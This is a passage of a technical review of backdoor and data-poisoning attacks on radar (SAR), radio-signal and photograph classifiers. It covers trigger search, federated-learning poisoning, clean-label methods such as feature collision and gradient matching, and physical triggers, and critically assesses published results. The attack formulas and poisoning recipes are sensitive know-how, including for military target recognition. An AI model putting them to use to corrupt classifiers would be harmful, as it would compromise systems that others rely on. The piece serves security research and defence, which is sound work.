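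Zeng and colleagues search for triggers with a genetic algorithm. It starts with random sets of pixels with random noise added, then over many generations mixes parts of different triggers, makes small random changes and keeps the best results. Because the search aims for both high success and low distance, there is usually no single best trigger. Given a candidate with 95% success and a distance of 4, for example, the algorithm would drop one with 94% success and a distance of 6, which is worse on both counts. It would keep one with 98% success and a distance of 10, which is better on success but worse on distance. The attacker can then choose among the remaining triggers.

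This kind of search can take a lot of computation. To measure a trigger's success properly, the attacker has to train a network on data that contain it. Testing fifty candidates in each of a hundred generations would mean training 5,000 networks, unless the attacker finds a faster way to estimate success. Training that many is feasible with a few thousand small radar images, but the attacker also needs data and a network similar to the victim's.

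Zeng and colleagues tested their method on six types of network and two data sets, MSTAR and FUSAR-Ship, the latter containing ship images from the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3. They report that it outperformed five existing backdoor attacks on attack success and $L_2$ distance. The publicly available abstract gives no success rates, distances or poisoning rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

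The $L_2$ distance is also a questionable measure of visibility for SAR, because a given change in brightness counts the same everywhere in the image. Speckle is stronger in brighter areas, so a change that stands out in a dark radar shadow could be lost on a bright vehicle. Analysts often view SAR images on a logarithmic scale, which exaggerates changes in dark areas.

### Was this the first SAR backdoor?

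Research on backdoors in SAR image classifiers already existed by the time Zeng and colleagues' article appeared in July 2026, although the article says there was none. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in SAR Target Recognition with ASCM-Based Physically Realizable Triggers*, by a different team whose first author is F. Zeng, was published in a radar journal in 2025. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, a January 2026 study by Hou, Zhang and colleagues, cites that paper when describing its own trigger.

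The overlap may be innocent. *CMo-IABA* cites the MSTAR website with an access date of 27 June 2025, so the paper was probably still unfinished in the year the other article came out.

A Chinese patent also looks like earlier work, but its seven inventors include all four *CMo-IABA* authors. In the patent, *Backdoor attack design and evaluation system and method*, Li, Weng and colleagues describe an automatically optimised trigger for SAR classifiers and also claim to be first. The same seven inventors describe a defence against such backdoors in a second patent, *Data enhancement system and method for SAR image DNN classification model*.

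Most earlier backdoor attacks in remote sensing used images other than radar. Xu and colleagues describe one attack on classifiers of aerial land-use photographs, and a stealthier one by Dräger and others that alters an image's wavelet components. The second also worked on segmentation models, which label every pixel. These attacks show that models trained on overhead images can be backdoored, but photographs do not contain the speckle found in radar images.

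Zeng and colleagues also claim, more narrowly, that they are the first to design a SAR backdoor automatically with several objectives and a constraint. This claim may well be right, but it concerns the search method and has little bearing on how vulnerable SAR classifiers are.

### Poisoning a jointly trained model

Hou and colleagues provide the most detailed public figures on a SAR backdoor. They study federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without sharing their images. A central server sends the current model to the participants, called clients. Each client trains it on its own images and returns the updated parameters, which the server combines. The simplest method is a weighted average:

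$$\theta^{r+1}=\sum_i \omega_i\,\theta_i^{r+1}$$

Here $\theta_i^{r+1}$ is client $i$'s version of the model in round $r+1$, and $\omega_i$ is that client's share of the training images. A malicious client adds a trigger to some of its images, relabels them as the target class and then trains as instructed. This is a dirty-label attack, but the false labels are hidden from the server because the images never leave the client.

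The experiments had ten clients, and the server picked half of them at random in each of 200 rounds. The images came from two datasets: MSTAR, with ten vehicle classes and 2,814 training images, and OpenSARShip, with six ship classes and 1,200 training images. In most tests, each client had a different mix of classes, as separate organisations probably would. The trigger was a bright 3×3-pixel patch that imitates a strong radar reflector.

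The table shows the results on MSTAR. The poisoning rate is the share of each malicious client's own images that the attacker altered.

| Method | What the server does | Attack success, 10% poisoned | Attack success, 20% poisoned | Attack success, 30% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Averages all updates | 88.5% | 95.7% | 97.3% | 88.7% |
| Krum | Keeps the update closest to its nearest neighbours | 42.1% | 55.7% | 63.0% | 87.9% |
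| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter | 36.8% | 49.1% | 57.8% | 88.1% |
| FedID | Tries to identify malicious clients during training | 12.3% | 18.7% | 25.4% | 89.7% |
| Lockdown | Confines clients to separate parts of the network | 10.7% | 16.2% | 22.9% | 89.2% |
| NADAFD | Uses the defence that Hou and colleagues propose | 3.2% | 5.7% | 8.9% | 91.0% |

Hou and colleagues do not state how many clients were malicious in this test. There were probably two, because the results at 20% are close to those of a separate test with two malicious clients. If so, and if the clients held similar numbers of images, the attacker altered only about 4% of all the training data. The attack still succeeded 95.7% of the time under plain averaging.

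With 20% poisoning, the plainly averaged model's clean accuracy was over six percentage points below the 95.0% it reached without an attack. The uneven mix of classes may explain part of the difference. A consortium that knew what accuracy to expect might still notice a loss of that size.

Krum offers limited protection here for two reasons. It assumes that honest updates resemble one another, but clients with different mixes of vehicles send different updates. With repeated poisoning on MSTAR, the attack succeeded against Krum 62.6% of the time when the classes were evenly spread, and 77.4% of the time when they were most uneven. Krum also needs at least $2f+3$ participants to guarantee protection against $f$ attackers. Five participants are enough for one attacker but not two, and if two of the ten clients are malicious, the server will pick both in about 22% of rounds.

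NADAFD's advantage looks smaller compared with defences built for backdoors. One of these, Lockdown, reduced attack success to 16.2% at 20% poisoning. Hou and colleagues also list FSBA as a defence, but the title of the article they cite for it describes a backdoor attack, so it is unclear what they tested. They state that NADAFD had the highest clean accuracy in every setting, but at 20% poisoning it scored 91.0%, below the 91.5% scored by RRPD, a method for purifying SAR images.

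Hou and colleagues must have excluded images from the target class when they calculated success rates. Each MSTAR class makes up between 8% and 11% of the test images, so if they had included those images, even a useless trigger would have scored around 7% to 10%. NADAFD's rates are lower, at 3.2% and 5.7%. Hou and colleagues do not report how often a network trained without poisoned data puts triggered images in the target class. With a clean error of 9% spread over nine wrong classes, about 1% would be typical, so some of the backdoor probably survived in the 5.7% case.

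With plain averaging on MSTAR, attack success was at least 92% even though the attackers poisoned data in only one round. Later rounds of honest training would normally weaken the backdoor. The result is hard to interpret because Hou and colleagues do not state when the poisoned round took place or whether the attackers enlarged their updates to outweigh everyone else's.

### Can speckle hide the trigger?

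Hou and colleagues argue that speckle makes SAR backdoors harder to detect than backdoors in photographs. They model the brightness $x$ of a pixel with a gamma distribution:

$$p(x)=\frac{L^L x^{L-1}}{\mu^L\,\Gamma(L)}\,e^{-Lx/\mu}$$

The brightness has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\mu/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of looks (independent views of the scene that the radar averages to reduce speckle). With one look, the standard deviation equals the mean.

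A single bright pixel is unremarkable. In a single-look, 128-by-128-pixel image of uniform ground, about 110 pixels would by chance be more than five times as bright as the average. A defender who deleted every such pixel would damage the image without knowing whether any belonged to a trigger.

Speckle hides a faint or scattered trigger much better than a compact bright one on open ground. If neighbouring pixels varied independently, the chance that a given three-by-three patch averaged five times the normal brightness would be less than one in a billion. Bright clusters are more common than that in real images because speckle is correlated between neighbouring pixels, and vehicles have strong reflectors of their own.

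Hou and colleagues also note that most of the energy in a SAR image lies at low spatial frequencies, in patterns that vary gradually across the image, and say they embed the trigger there, where it is harder to see. Photographs share this property, so it is not specific to radar. A three-by-three patch also needs high frequencies to keep its edges sharp and would blur over a larger area without them, so the description leaves unclear what the trigger looks like in the final images.

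Speckle can also hide an attack from a server that sees only parameter updates. It makes clients' images differ at random, so honest updates differ too, and a defence that looks for outliers may mistake these differences for attacks. This is plausible, but Hou and colleagues do not isolate the effect by repeating the same attack with different amounts of speckle. They vary the speckle only in a separate test, which measures how well the model classifies noisy images without the trigger, not how often the trigger works.

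This network learned to recognize a bright patch as a trigger despite the speckle, with a 95.7% success rate. A trigger that really resembled speckle should be harder to learn, and this result does not measure how well one would work.

### How the defence works

NADAFD adds three steps to federated training. The server applies a wavelet transform to each client's update to separate coarse patterns from fine ones, and marks where the clients differ most. It then creates extra training images containing artificial speckle and a trigger-like pattern, and sends them to the clients with correct labels. It also gives less weight to clients whose updates or predictions change sharply between rounds, and excludes the most erratic clients.

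Hou and colleagues removed each step of the defence in turn. Against repeated poisoning on MSTAR with uneven classes, the full defence held attack success to 9.3%. Success rose to 25.3% without the wavelet comparison between clients, 16.4% without the extra training images and 14.9% without the client weighting. The step that models speckle directly mattered less than the wavelet comparison.

The extra training images raise a serious question about the test. In slightly different notation, the formula for them is

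$$x_{\text{adv}} = x\odot(1+N)+\xi\,Q\odot M$$

Here $N$ is artificial speckle, $M$ marks suspicious regions, $\xi$ sets the strength of the added pattern, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The pattern itself is $Q$, the symbol Hou and colleagues also use for the attacker's trigger. They do not explain how a server that has never seen a triggered image would obtain this pattern. The wavelet comparison cannot provide it because, as they acknowledge, it marks where clients' updates disagree rather than the trigger's exact location.

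A reader cannot tell whether the server used the real trigger or some other pattern. If it used the real trigger, honest clients were training on triggered images with correct labels, which would directly teach the network to ignore the trigger. A real defender could do this only if they already knew the trigger, so the 5.7% would be far too optimistic. If the server used another pattern, the result is more impressive.

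Hou and colleagues also chose the defence's settings partly to minimise attack success, another quantity that a defender cannot measure without the trigger. They report attack success below 3% in those tuning tests, with 30% of clients malicious and 30% of those clients' images poisoned. Their main results are higher, at 8.9% with 30% of images poisoned and 10.2% with three malicious clients, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

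### Edited images and real radar echoes

Hou and colleagues add the trigger to finished images, and the abstract of *CMo-IABA* also describes a trigger made of altered pixels. Editing images is realistic for poisoning, because someone who supplies or stores training images can do it, but much less realistic for activating the backdoor. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) points out that a SAR system forms its images internally, so an outsider would struggle to alter them and could more easily place objects near the target.

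A real object does not simply add brightness to a pixel. Each pixel combines echoes that have both strength and phase. If the existing echo has strength $s$ and a new object adds an echo of strength $b$, the pixel's new strength is

$$\sqrt{s^2+b^2+2sb\cos\psi}$$

where $\psi$ is the difference in phase between the two echoes. With $s=10$ and $b=5$, the result can be anything from 5 to 15. The same object may brighten the pixel on one pass of the radar and darken it on another, after a tiny change in viewing position. Software that adds 5 to the stored value always gives 15.

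The object's echo also spreads over several pixels, in a pattern that depends on the radar's bandwidth and flight path. A three-by-three square may have edges that no real reflector would produce. If the network learned to respond to those edges, a real reflector might not activate the backdoor.

*SAR-AE-SFP* (Cui, Duan and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar criticism of evasion attacks, and calls those that imitate radar scattering but skip the actual imaging process "pseudo physics". *SAR目标识别对抗攻击综述*, a 2024 survey of attacks on SAR target recognition, also distinguishes changes to the finished image from changes to the target's response and the returning signal. Reflector-based attacks make the second kind of change, but the figures from Hou and colleagues come from changing the finished image.

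### How much MSTAR can show

Both studies use MSTAR partly because there are few alternatives. *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures* (2025) notes that few measured SAR data sets are public and that earlier work has focused on MSTAR and on SAMPLE, which pairs measured images with synthetic ones.

The vehicle is always at the centre of an MSTAR image, so a trigger at a fixed position in the image is also fixed relative to the vehicle. In operation, software must first find possible targets in a large scene and crop an image around each. Small errors in that step would move the trigger. Neither the figures from Hou and colleagues nor the abstract of *CMo-IABA* shows how much such movement would matter.

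The reliance on background clutter that *SRAW-Attack* describes could also affect how well a trigger works. Gao and colleagues mention another study that found this reliance, where training on deliberately altered images moved the network's attention back to the vehicle. A trigger placed in the background may be easy to learn for a network that already uses the background, but it might work less well against one that focuses on the vehicle.

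MSTAR also makes the federated test easier for the defender, because all ten clients had images from the same measurement programme. Real organisations might use different radars, resolutions and viewing angles, so their honest updates would differ more. This would make it harder to distinguish an attacker from an honest client with an unusual radar using a defence based on disagreement between clients.

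### Radar data other than SAR images

The published attacks found against range-profile classifiers are evasion attacks, not backdoor or poisoning attacks. Gao and colleagues list four studies, three using profiles of Yak-42, An-26 and Cessna aircraft and one using profiles reconstructed from MSTAR. Most of the attacks change every range cell in the stored profile, while one uses a jammer to insert pulses into selected cells. Gao and colleagues consider the jammer attack more practical but note that it ignores the aircraft's changing orientation.

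Orientation would matter for a backdoor too. If an aircraft with a 34-metre wingspan is seen from the front and turns by one degree, a reflector on its wingtip moves about 30 centimetres along the radar's line of sight. That is a whole range cell for the 500 MHz radar in the earlier example. An attacker editing stored profiles could keep a trigger in the same cell, but the echo from a real reflector would move. A successful backdoor on edited profiles would therefore be weak evidence that one using a physical reflector would work.

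Gao and colleagues also warn about backdoors in pre-trained models. Radar developers may depend on these models because they often have only a few examples of an uncooperative target. Such backdoors have worked in RF fingerprinting, but Gao and colleagues do not report testing them on radar.

Micro-Doppler classifiers use the small frequency shifts caused by moving parts, such as a walking person's limbs or a helicopter's blades. Yang and Yang (2026), in *面向雷达微多普勒特征的人体步态识别攻击方法研究*, attack systems that recognise people by the way they walk. Their evasion attack steers the classifier towards a chosen wrong answer without access to the model. Across seven network designs, its success rate was higher than the next-best method's by about 7% on a gait data set and 4% on an identity data set.

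A single literature search covering range profiles, radar emitter identification and jamming recognition found no backdoor studies. This is weak evidence that none exist, because one search can easily miss work and much of the research in this field may be classified. No separate searches covered inverse SAR, which forms an image from the target's own motion, or micro-Doppler, so even less can be concluded about them.

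There is little reason to think that emitter identification would resist a backdoor. It identifies a radar transmitter from its pulses, which is close to RF fingerprinting and can use the same kind of I/Q data. Jamming recognition, which identifies the type of interference, is similarly close to modulation classification. Backdoors have worked on both RF fingerprinting and modulation classification, so the lack of published radar attacks may simply reflect how little radar data is public.

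## Can a backdoor be planted without changing any labels?

Most of the attacks described so far leave false labels in the training data, which can expose them. A reviewer can notice that an image labelled T-72 shows a BMP-2, even if the trigger is invisible. A separate model can also classify every training example and flag those whose labels disagree with its predictions. Radio engineers can check labels without a neural network. Huang, Liu and Wang explain in *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers* that certain fourth-order statistics help identify a modulation and do not change when the signal rotates. A QAM16 signal that an attacker has rotated and relabelled as 8PSK, as in the 2019 attack, would therefore still test as QAM16.

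In a clean-label attack, the attacker usually alters only examples that already belong to the target class, so every label is true and none reveals the attack. A reviewer would have to notice the alteration itself, which may be a faint disturbance in a noisy signal. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks generally succeed less often than attacks that change labels, even with the higher poisoning rate they need.

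### Why correct labels make the attack harder

Most classifiers train with a loss of $\ell=-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. If $z$ is the network's raw score for that class, then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}=-(1-p)$$

A training example pushes up the score for its label with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network already gives that label. Suppose a network has already learned to recognise vehicles, and an attacker gives an image of vehicle B the false label A. Based on the vehicle's real features, the network gives A a probability of perhaps 0.01, so the push is 0.99 and training strongly favours learning the trigger.

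If the image shows vehicle A, the vehicle's own features may already give label A a probability of $p=0.99$. The push toward that label is then only $1-p=0.01$, and the network can become slightly more confident without using the trigger. It might still learn the trigger early in training, before it can recognize the vehicles.

Dao, Doan and Wong (2026), in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, tested whether a backdoor could be planted in photograph classifiers without changing labels. Their triggers were sunglasses and a fake beard for face recognition, and a tennis ball and a phone for animal classification. In the simplest test, they added the trigger to about 30 correctly labelled examples of the target class. The attack success rate was between 0.0% and 0.1% in all eight settings. With mislabelled photographs of the trigger object, it was between 56% and 100%.

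### Adding a regular signal

One solution is to give the network a signal that it can learn very easily. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, add the same faint pattern $v$ to a fraction $\alpha$ of the target class $t$ and leave everything else alone:

$$(x,\,t)\;\longrightarrow\;(x+v,\,t)$$

At test time, the attacker adds $v$ to an example of another class, hoping the network will classify it as $t$. The attacker does not need to choose that other class in advance or know anything about the network.

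The fraction $\alpha$ is hard to choose. If it is too small, the network is rarely trained on the pattern, but if it is too large, the network may come to depend on the pattern and fail to recognise unaltered examples of the target class. Barni and colleagues say the network should treat the pattern as sufficient for the target class but not necessary.

For handwritten digits, the trigger was a ramp, a gradual increase in brightness from one side of the image to the other. Clean accuracy stayed above 97%, but the attack's success depended heavily on the target digit. With 20% of the target digit's training examples altered, the success rate ranged from 23% to 77% across four target digits. With 40% altered, it ranged from 69% to 91%, and making the ramp twice as strong at test time as in training raised that range to between 86% and 99%. The stronger ramp never appears in the training data,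 so it does not make the poisoning easier to detect.

The ramp worked poorly on traffic signs because the network had trouble detecting it against a textured background, so Barni and colleagues switched to a sinusoid, a regular ripple in brightness. They report the average success rate for only the seven easiest signs to attack out of fifteen, so the average over all fifteen must be lower. Speckled radar images resemble the textured signs more than they resemble digits on a dark background, and a pattern that works on one sensor may well fail on another.

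Barni and colleagues conclude that their method needs far more altered examples than dirty-label attacks, which they say can succeed with 1% to 4%. They do not say what total those percentages refer to. If it is the whole training set, the gap is much smaller than it looks, because 20% to 40% of the examples of one of the ten digits is only 2% to 4% of the set.

### Weakening the genuine features

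Another solution is to make the altered examples hard to classify without the trigger. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Madry do this in two ways. One uses a generative network to blend an image towards another class. The other looks for a small change $\eta$ that makes the image as hard as possible for a network $g$ that the attacker has trained:

$$\eta^*=\arg\max_{\lVert\eta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(g(x+\eta),\,t\big)$$

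The attacker applies the change, which the limit $\varepsilon$ keeps small, then adds the trigger and keeps the correct label. If the weakened image is also harder for the victim's network to classify, $p$ is lower and the push $1-p$ is larger, so the network is more likely to learn the trigger.

Weakening the features as well as adding the trigger greatly reduced the number of altered examples the attack needed in tests on small photographs. Altering 75 of the 5,000 examples in the target class gave a success rate above 50% for half of the classes, while adding the trigger alone was ineffective with fewer than 300 altered examples. Larger changes made the attack more successful but also made the labels less plausible, which limits how much an attacker can weaken the features without raising suspicion. This limit may be looser for radio signals, because a person can't judge a plot of I/Q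 samples as easily as a photograph.

The method did poorly when Dao and colleagues tried it with physical objects. Its success rate was 1.7% or less in seven of eight settings and 12.6% in the other. The test was demanding because the training images contained a pasted picture of the object, while the test images contained the object itself.

### Keeping the trigger out of the training data

A reviewer could still find the trigger in both kinds of poisoned data. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) keep the trigger secret until test time.

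Their approach, called feature collision, uses the values that a network computes just before its final decision. Write these values as $h(x)$. Let $x_t$ be an example of the target class, $x_s$ an example of the class the attacker wants to disguise, and $\tau$ the trigger. The attacker looks for a small change $q$ to the target example:

$$\min_{\lVert q\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\lVert h(x_t+q)-h(x_s+\tau)\big\rVert^2$$

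The result still looks like $x_t$ to a person, and its label is correct, but its features in the network resemble those of a triggered example of the other class. Training on it makes the network's final layer assign this region of feature space to the target class. When the attacker later presents a real triggered example, it falls in the same region.

Feature collision only works if $h$ stays roughly the same. Retraining just the final layer of a downloaded network doesn't change $h$, but training the whole network does, and the two examples may then no longer coincide. *Sleeper Agent* (2021) states that feature collision is not effective on models trained from scratch. Similarly, when Dao and colleagues retrained whole networks on their animal photographs, the method of Saha and colleagues succeeded 1.1% of the time with the tennis ball and 0.1% with the phone.

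*Sleeper Agent* describes a method that matches the effect on training instead. Mislabelled examples with the trigger would change the network's parameters in a certain direction, $u_{\text{false}}$. The attacker alters correctly labelled examples so that they change the parameters in nearly the same direction, $u_{\text{true}}$:

$$\min\;\; 1-\cos\big(u_{\text{true}},\,u_{\text{false}}\big)$$

The directions shift during training, so the attacker repeatedly retrains a substitute network while preparing the data. Dao and colleagues compared attacks and found that this method succeeded 62.9% of the time with the tennis ball and 51.1% with the phone. Their refinement of it reached 74.2% and 65.5%.

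The refined method depends on knowing the design of the victim's network. When the substitute and the victim shared a design, success with the tennis ball was between 82% and 92% for three convolutional networks and 22% for a small transformer. When the designs differed, success never exceeded 2.4%. Preparing the data with all four designs at once raised success to between 87% and 94% for the convolutional networks and 37% for the transformer. However, the victim's design was always one of the four, so this experiment does not show that the attack works on an unfamiliar design.

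### A hidden backdoor in a modulation classifier

Huang and colleagues brought feature collision to radio in 2023. In their example, the attacker wants a receiver to mistake 8PSK for BPSK, which encodes data in two opposite phases. The trigger is a run of random values added at a random position in a signal. The attacker makes tiny changes to BPSK signals until they produce internal values in the network similar to those from 8PSK signals with the trigger. The altered signals still look like BPSK on a plot of I against Q, and Huang and colleagues expect conventional statistical methods to classify them as BPSK too.

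At each signal-to-noise ratio, the training data contained 250 signals of 8PSK and 250 labelled BPSK. The attack altered 100 of the BPSK signals, or 40% of the target class and 20% of the whole set. With a trigger covering about a third of each signal, it succeeded almost 100% of the time at every signal-to-noise ratio. The network made few errors on clean signals when the ratio was above −5 decibels.

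Huang and colleagues tested the attack under conditions that favoured the attacker. They used the features of a pre-trained network to prepare the poisoned signals, then fine-tuned a classifier for the two modulations. This is much closer to the setting where feature collision works than to training from scratch. They did not test whether the backdoor would work on a different network.

The paper also does not report how a network trained on clean data classifies 8PSK signals with the trigger. The changes to the training data are tiny, but the full trigger has to appear at test time, and the paper does not state how strong it is relative to the signal. A strong trigger might confuse any classifier. Because there are only two classes, every triggered 8PSK signal that the network misclassifies counts as a successful attack.

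Huang and colleagues propose activation clustering as a defence. It groups training examples by the values in the network's last hidden layer. The signals labelled BPSK split into two groups, one clean and one altered, and the method worked reliably for triggers long enough to be useful. The altered group is fairly easy to find when it makes up 40% of a class, so an attack that needed only 2% would be a harder test.

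Salmi and Bogucka list two clean-label attacks on radio classifiers that use projected gradient descent, which improves a disturbance in small steps while keeping it within a size limit. One is the hidden backdoor, and the other comes from a companion paper on authenticating transmitters. The same three researchers wrote both papers, so the second extends the method to another task but does not independently replicate the first.

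### Correct labels when the attacker runs the training

Tang and colleagues compare dirty-label and clean-label attacks on the same modulation and fingerprinting data. They believe theirs is the first clean-label attack on radio signals, although the hidden backdoor appeared a year earlier. The attacker works for the company that trains the model, as in the 2023 attack that they extend. In the clean-label version, the attacker cannot change labels but still controls the signals and the training procedure.

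That control removes most of the difficulty that correct labels normally create. Leaving out the weights and a penalty on the trigger's size, the clean-label version trains the network with

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in C}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\in P}\frac{1}{\ell\big(f_\theta(T_\delta(x)),\,y\big)}$$

where $C$ and $P$ are the unaltered and altered examples and $T_\delta$ adds the trigger $\delta$. The second sum is small only when the loss on triggered signals is large, which means that the network gets them wrong. The labels in the data set are correct, but the procedure trains the network to disagree with them. A customer who trained on the same data in the ordinary way would minimise $\ell$, not $1/\ell$, and might end up with no backdoor. The experiment is therefore evidence about a dishonest training company and says very little about a dishonest supplier of data.

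The formula includes the signal's true class but not the attacker's target class. With two classes, any wrong answer is the target, but with 24 modulations there are 23 wrong answers, and nothing in the formula makes the target more likely than the others. Tang and colleagues nevertheless report that triggered signals were almost always classified as the target, so their software probably does something that the formula omits.

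The paper reports over 99.2% success for both versions, based on the lowest dirty-label result, 99.28% on fingerprinting. The lowest clean-label result was 99.54%, on modulation, so the clean-label attack was no less successful by this measure. However, the dirty-label averages cover every possible target class, while the clean-label averages cover three chosen at random.

The clean-label attack needed a much larger trigger than the dirty-label attack, which uses false labels. Tang and colleagues measure trigger size by dividing the energy of the change by that of the signal. On modulation data, this ratio was 0.084 to 0.091 for the clean-label attack and 0.011 to 0.012 for the dirty-label attack. They consider any ratio below 1 stealthy, which is generous, since a trigger with a ratio of 1 would have as much energy as the signal. The ratio is also averaged over the whole signal, although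 the trigger occupies at most a tenth of the samples. If the signal's power is evenly spread, the clean-label trigger has about 90% of the signal's power where it occurs, compared with about 12% for the dirty-label trigger.

The clean-label trigger was larger still without a step that weakens the signals' genuine features. On modulation data, its size was about 0.3 and the attack succeeded around 96% of the time. Adding that step cut the size to about 0.09 and raised success to nearly 100%. This fits the earlier explanation that the network learns a fainter trigger when the genuine features are less useful.

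Attacking fingerprinting also required altering more signals when the labels stayed correct. The dirty-label attack reached a high, stable success rate with just over 1.4% of the training data altered, while the clean-label attack needed 4% to exceed a 99% success rate. On modulation data, 1.4% was enough for both attacks.

Both the clean-label and dirty-label versions passed the two backdoor checks that Tang and colleagues tried. Neural Cleanse gave every model a score below its alarm threshold of 2, and STRIP gave similar results for backdoored and clean models. Correct labels cannot explain these results, because the dirty-label version also passed and neither check uses training labels. Tang and colleagues consider the clean-label version harder to detect during training but easier to detect in use because its trigger is larger.

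A third group hides the trigger in a signal's wavelet components. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Wavelet Domain Frequency Steganography Backdoor Attack for Misleading Automatic Modulation Classification*, adapt the trigger to each signal, so a defender cannot search for one repeated pattern. They report that the attack was more effective and stealthier than existing methods and evaded several defences. Salmi and Bogucka describe it as clean-label, but the paper's abstract has no mention of labels and no success rates, so the paper adds little to the comparison.

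### How the two kinds compare

Poisoning rates in the table are shares of the whole training set. The figures in brackets are the clean accuracy of models trained without poisoning. In the two rows for animal photographs, the triggers are the tennis ball and the phone, and the whole network was retrained.

| Attack | Labels of altered examples | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | What the attacker needs to know or control |
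|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase rotation, two modulations (2019) | False | Probably 6% | Above 90% | Close to normal | Nothing about the model |
| Tang and colleagues, modulation | False | Up to 10% | 100% | 92.1–92.5% (92.5%) | The training procedure |
| Same study, modulation | Correct | Up to 10% | 99.5–100% | 92.6–93.5% (92.5%) | The training procedure |
| Same study, fingerprinting | False | Up to 10% | 99.3–99.6% | 97.7–98.6% (98.2%) | The training procedure |
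| Same study, fingerprinting | Correct | Up to 10% | 99.8–100% | 97.7–98.3% (98.2%) | The training procedure |
| Huang and colleagues, two modulations | Correct | 20% | Almost 100% | Few errors above −5 dB | The pre-trained model's features |
| Barni and colleagues, digits | Correct | 2–4% | 23–91% | Above 97% | Nothing about the model |
| Dao and colleagues, animal photographs | False | About 0.2% | 56–73% | Less than 2% lower | Nothing about the model |
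| Same study, animal photographs | Correct | About 0.2% | 62–75% | Less than 2% lower | The model's design |

Three of these studies directly compare clean-label and dirty-label attacks. Huang and colleagues simulated the 2019 rotation attack, with 400 altered signals, alongside their own. Correct labels generally make attacks weaker, but in the experiments by Tang and colleagues and by Dao and colleagues, the clean-label attack did about as well as the dirty-label one. This may be because the clean-label attacker had a substantial advantage in both cases, either running the training or knowing the network's design. The digit experiment is the only clean-label test in the table without such an advantage, and its results were the least reliable. No radio experiment here tests an attacker who can alter correctly labelled signals but knows nothing about the model.

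Dao and colleagues' success rates may also be a little high, because they measured success on all the photographs of the disguised class with the trigger, including the half they had used to prepare the poisoned data.

### Could innocent inputs activate the backdoor?

A network can memorise a fixed digital pattern because it is the same every time. A physical trigger such as a tennis ball varies in size, position and lighting from one photograph to the next, so Dao and colleagues argue that a physical backdoor has to generalise. They design their alterations to teach the network the object's features. When they magnified the changes to one koala photograph, several shapes resembling tennis balls appeared.

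The same generality could activate the backdoor by accident. A rule broad enough to recognise a tennis ball in poor light might also match a lemon, and the model would then output the target class with no attacker involved.

Accidental activation of this kind would make a backdoor easier to discover, but it might not show up in accuracy figures. Suppose an animal classifier processes 50,000 photographs a day, one in a hundred contains something that resembles a tennis ball, and a tenth of those activate the backdoor. The model would mislabel 50 photographs a day as koalas. Accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points, but if real koalas were rare, anyone who checked the photographs labelled as koalas would quickly notice the errors. If the test set contained no objects like tennis balls, measured accuracy would not fall at all.

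The same mistake could happen in many ways with sensor data. A radar trigger that imitates a strong reflector could resemble a fence post or the corner of a lorry, and a radio trigger could resemble interference from another transmitter. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues report testing whether ordinary interference activates their backdoors.

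## Do triggers work when they are physical objects or transmitted signals?

An attacker who edits a recording can set every value the classifier receives, but one who uses a metal plate or a transmitter controls only what happens in front of the sensor. Physics and signal processing then determine what reaches the classifier. The tests with tennis balls and phones showed that everyday objects can work as triggers for photograph classifiers, but a radar or radio receiver changes a trigger in ways that a camera does not.

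### What changes on the way to the classifier

The power of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so moving a reflector from 0.8 to 2 metres away makes its echo about 39 times weaker. The echo from a person carrying the reflector weakens by a similar factor, so the reflector may still stand out against the person. But the receiver's noise stays the same, so both echoes are weaker relative to it.

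Angle can matter even more, because a flat metal plate acts much like a mirror. Tilting the plate by 5 degrees turns the reflected beam by 10 degrees, so at a distance of 1.6 metres the centre of the beam would miss the radar by 28 centimetres.

Signal processing can also remove a trigger. Many radars that monitor people subtract stationary echoes so that furniture does not hide movement, and this step could delete the echo of a reflector fixed to a wall. Radio receivers often correct a signal's strength and phase and try to undo distortion, which could also remove a trigger that consists of such changes.

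*Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) was an early demonstration that small changes to a trigger can greatly reduce an attack's success. The attack targeted classifiers of small photographs, with a 3×3-pixel square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. It succeeded 100% of the time when the square stayed in place, but less than half the time when the square moved by two or three pixels. Darkening the square's lighter pixels also sharply reduced success, while brightening them made little difference.

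Their remedy was to vary the trigger during training. In the notation used earlier, and leaving out the weights, the network minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in C}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\sum_{x\in P}\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(R(T(x))),t\big)\Big]$$

where $R$ is a random transformation, such as flipping the image or shrinking and shifting it, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over these transformations. Shrinking test images by four pixels and padding them at random had cut the success of an ordinary backdoor from 100% to 1.6% on one network. After training with random transformations, success stayed at 100%. An attacker who only supplies data could approximate this by transforming each altered example differently.

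Li and colleagues also printed some triggered images and photographed them from near and far. The ordinary backdoor failed, while the one trained with variations worked on every photograph. They do not say how many photographs they took, and they added the trigger to each image before printing. The test shows that a backdoor can survive a camera's distortions, but it did not use a separate object in a real scene as the trigger. Flips and shifts also poorly imitate how a reflector's radar echo changes with viewing angle.

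### A metal plate in front of a radar

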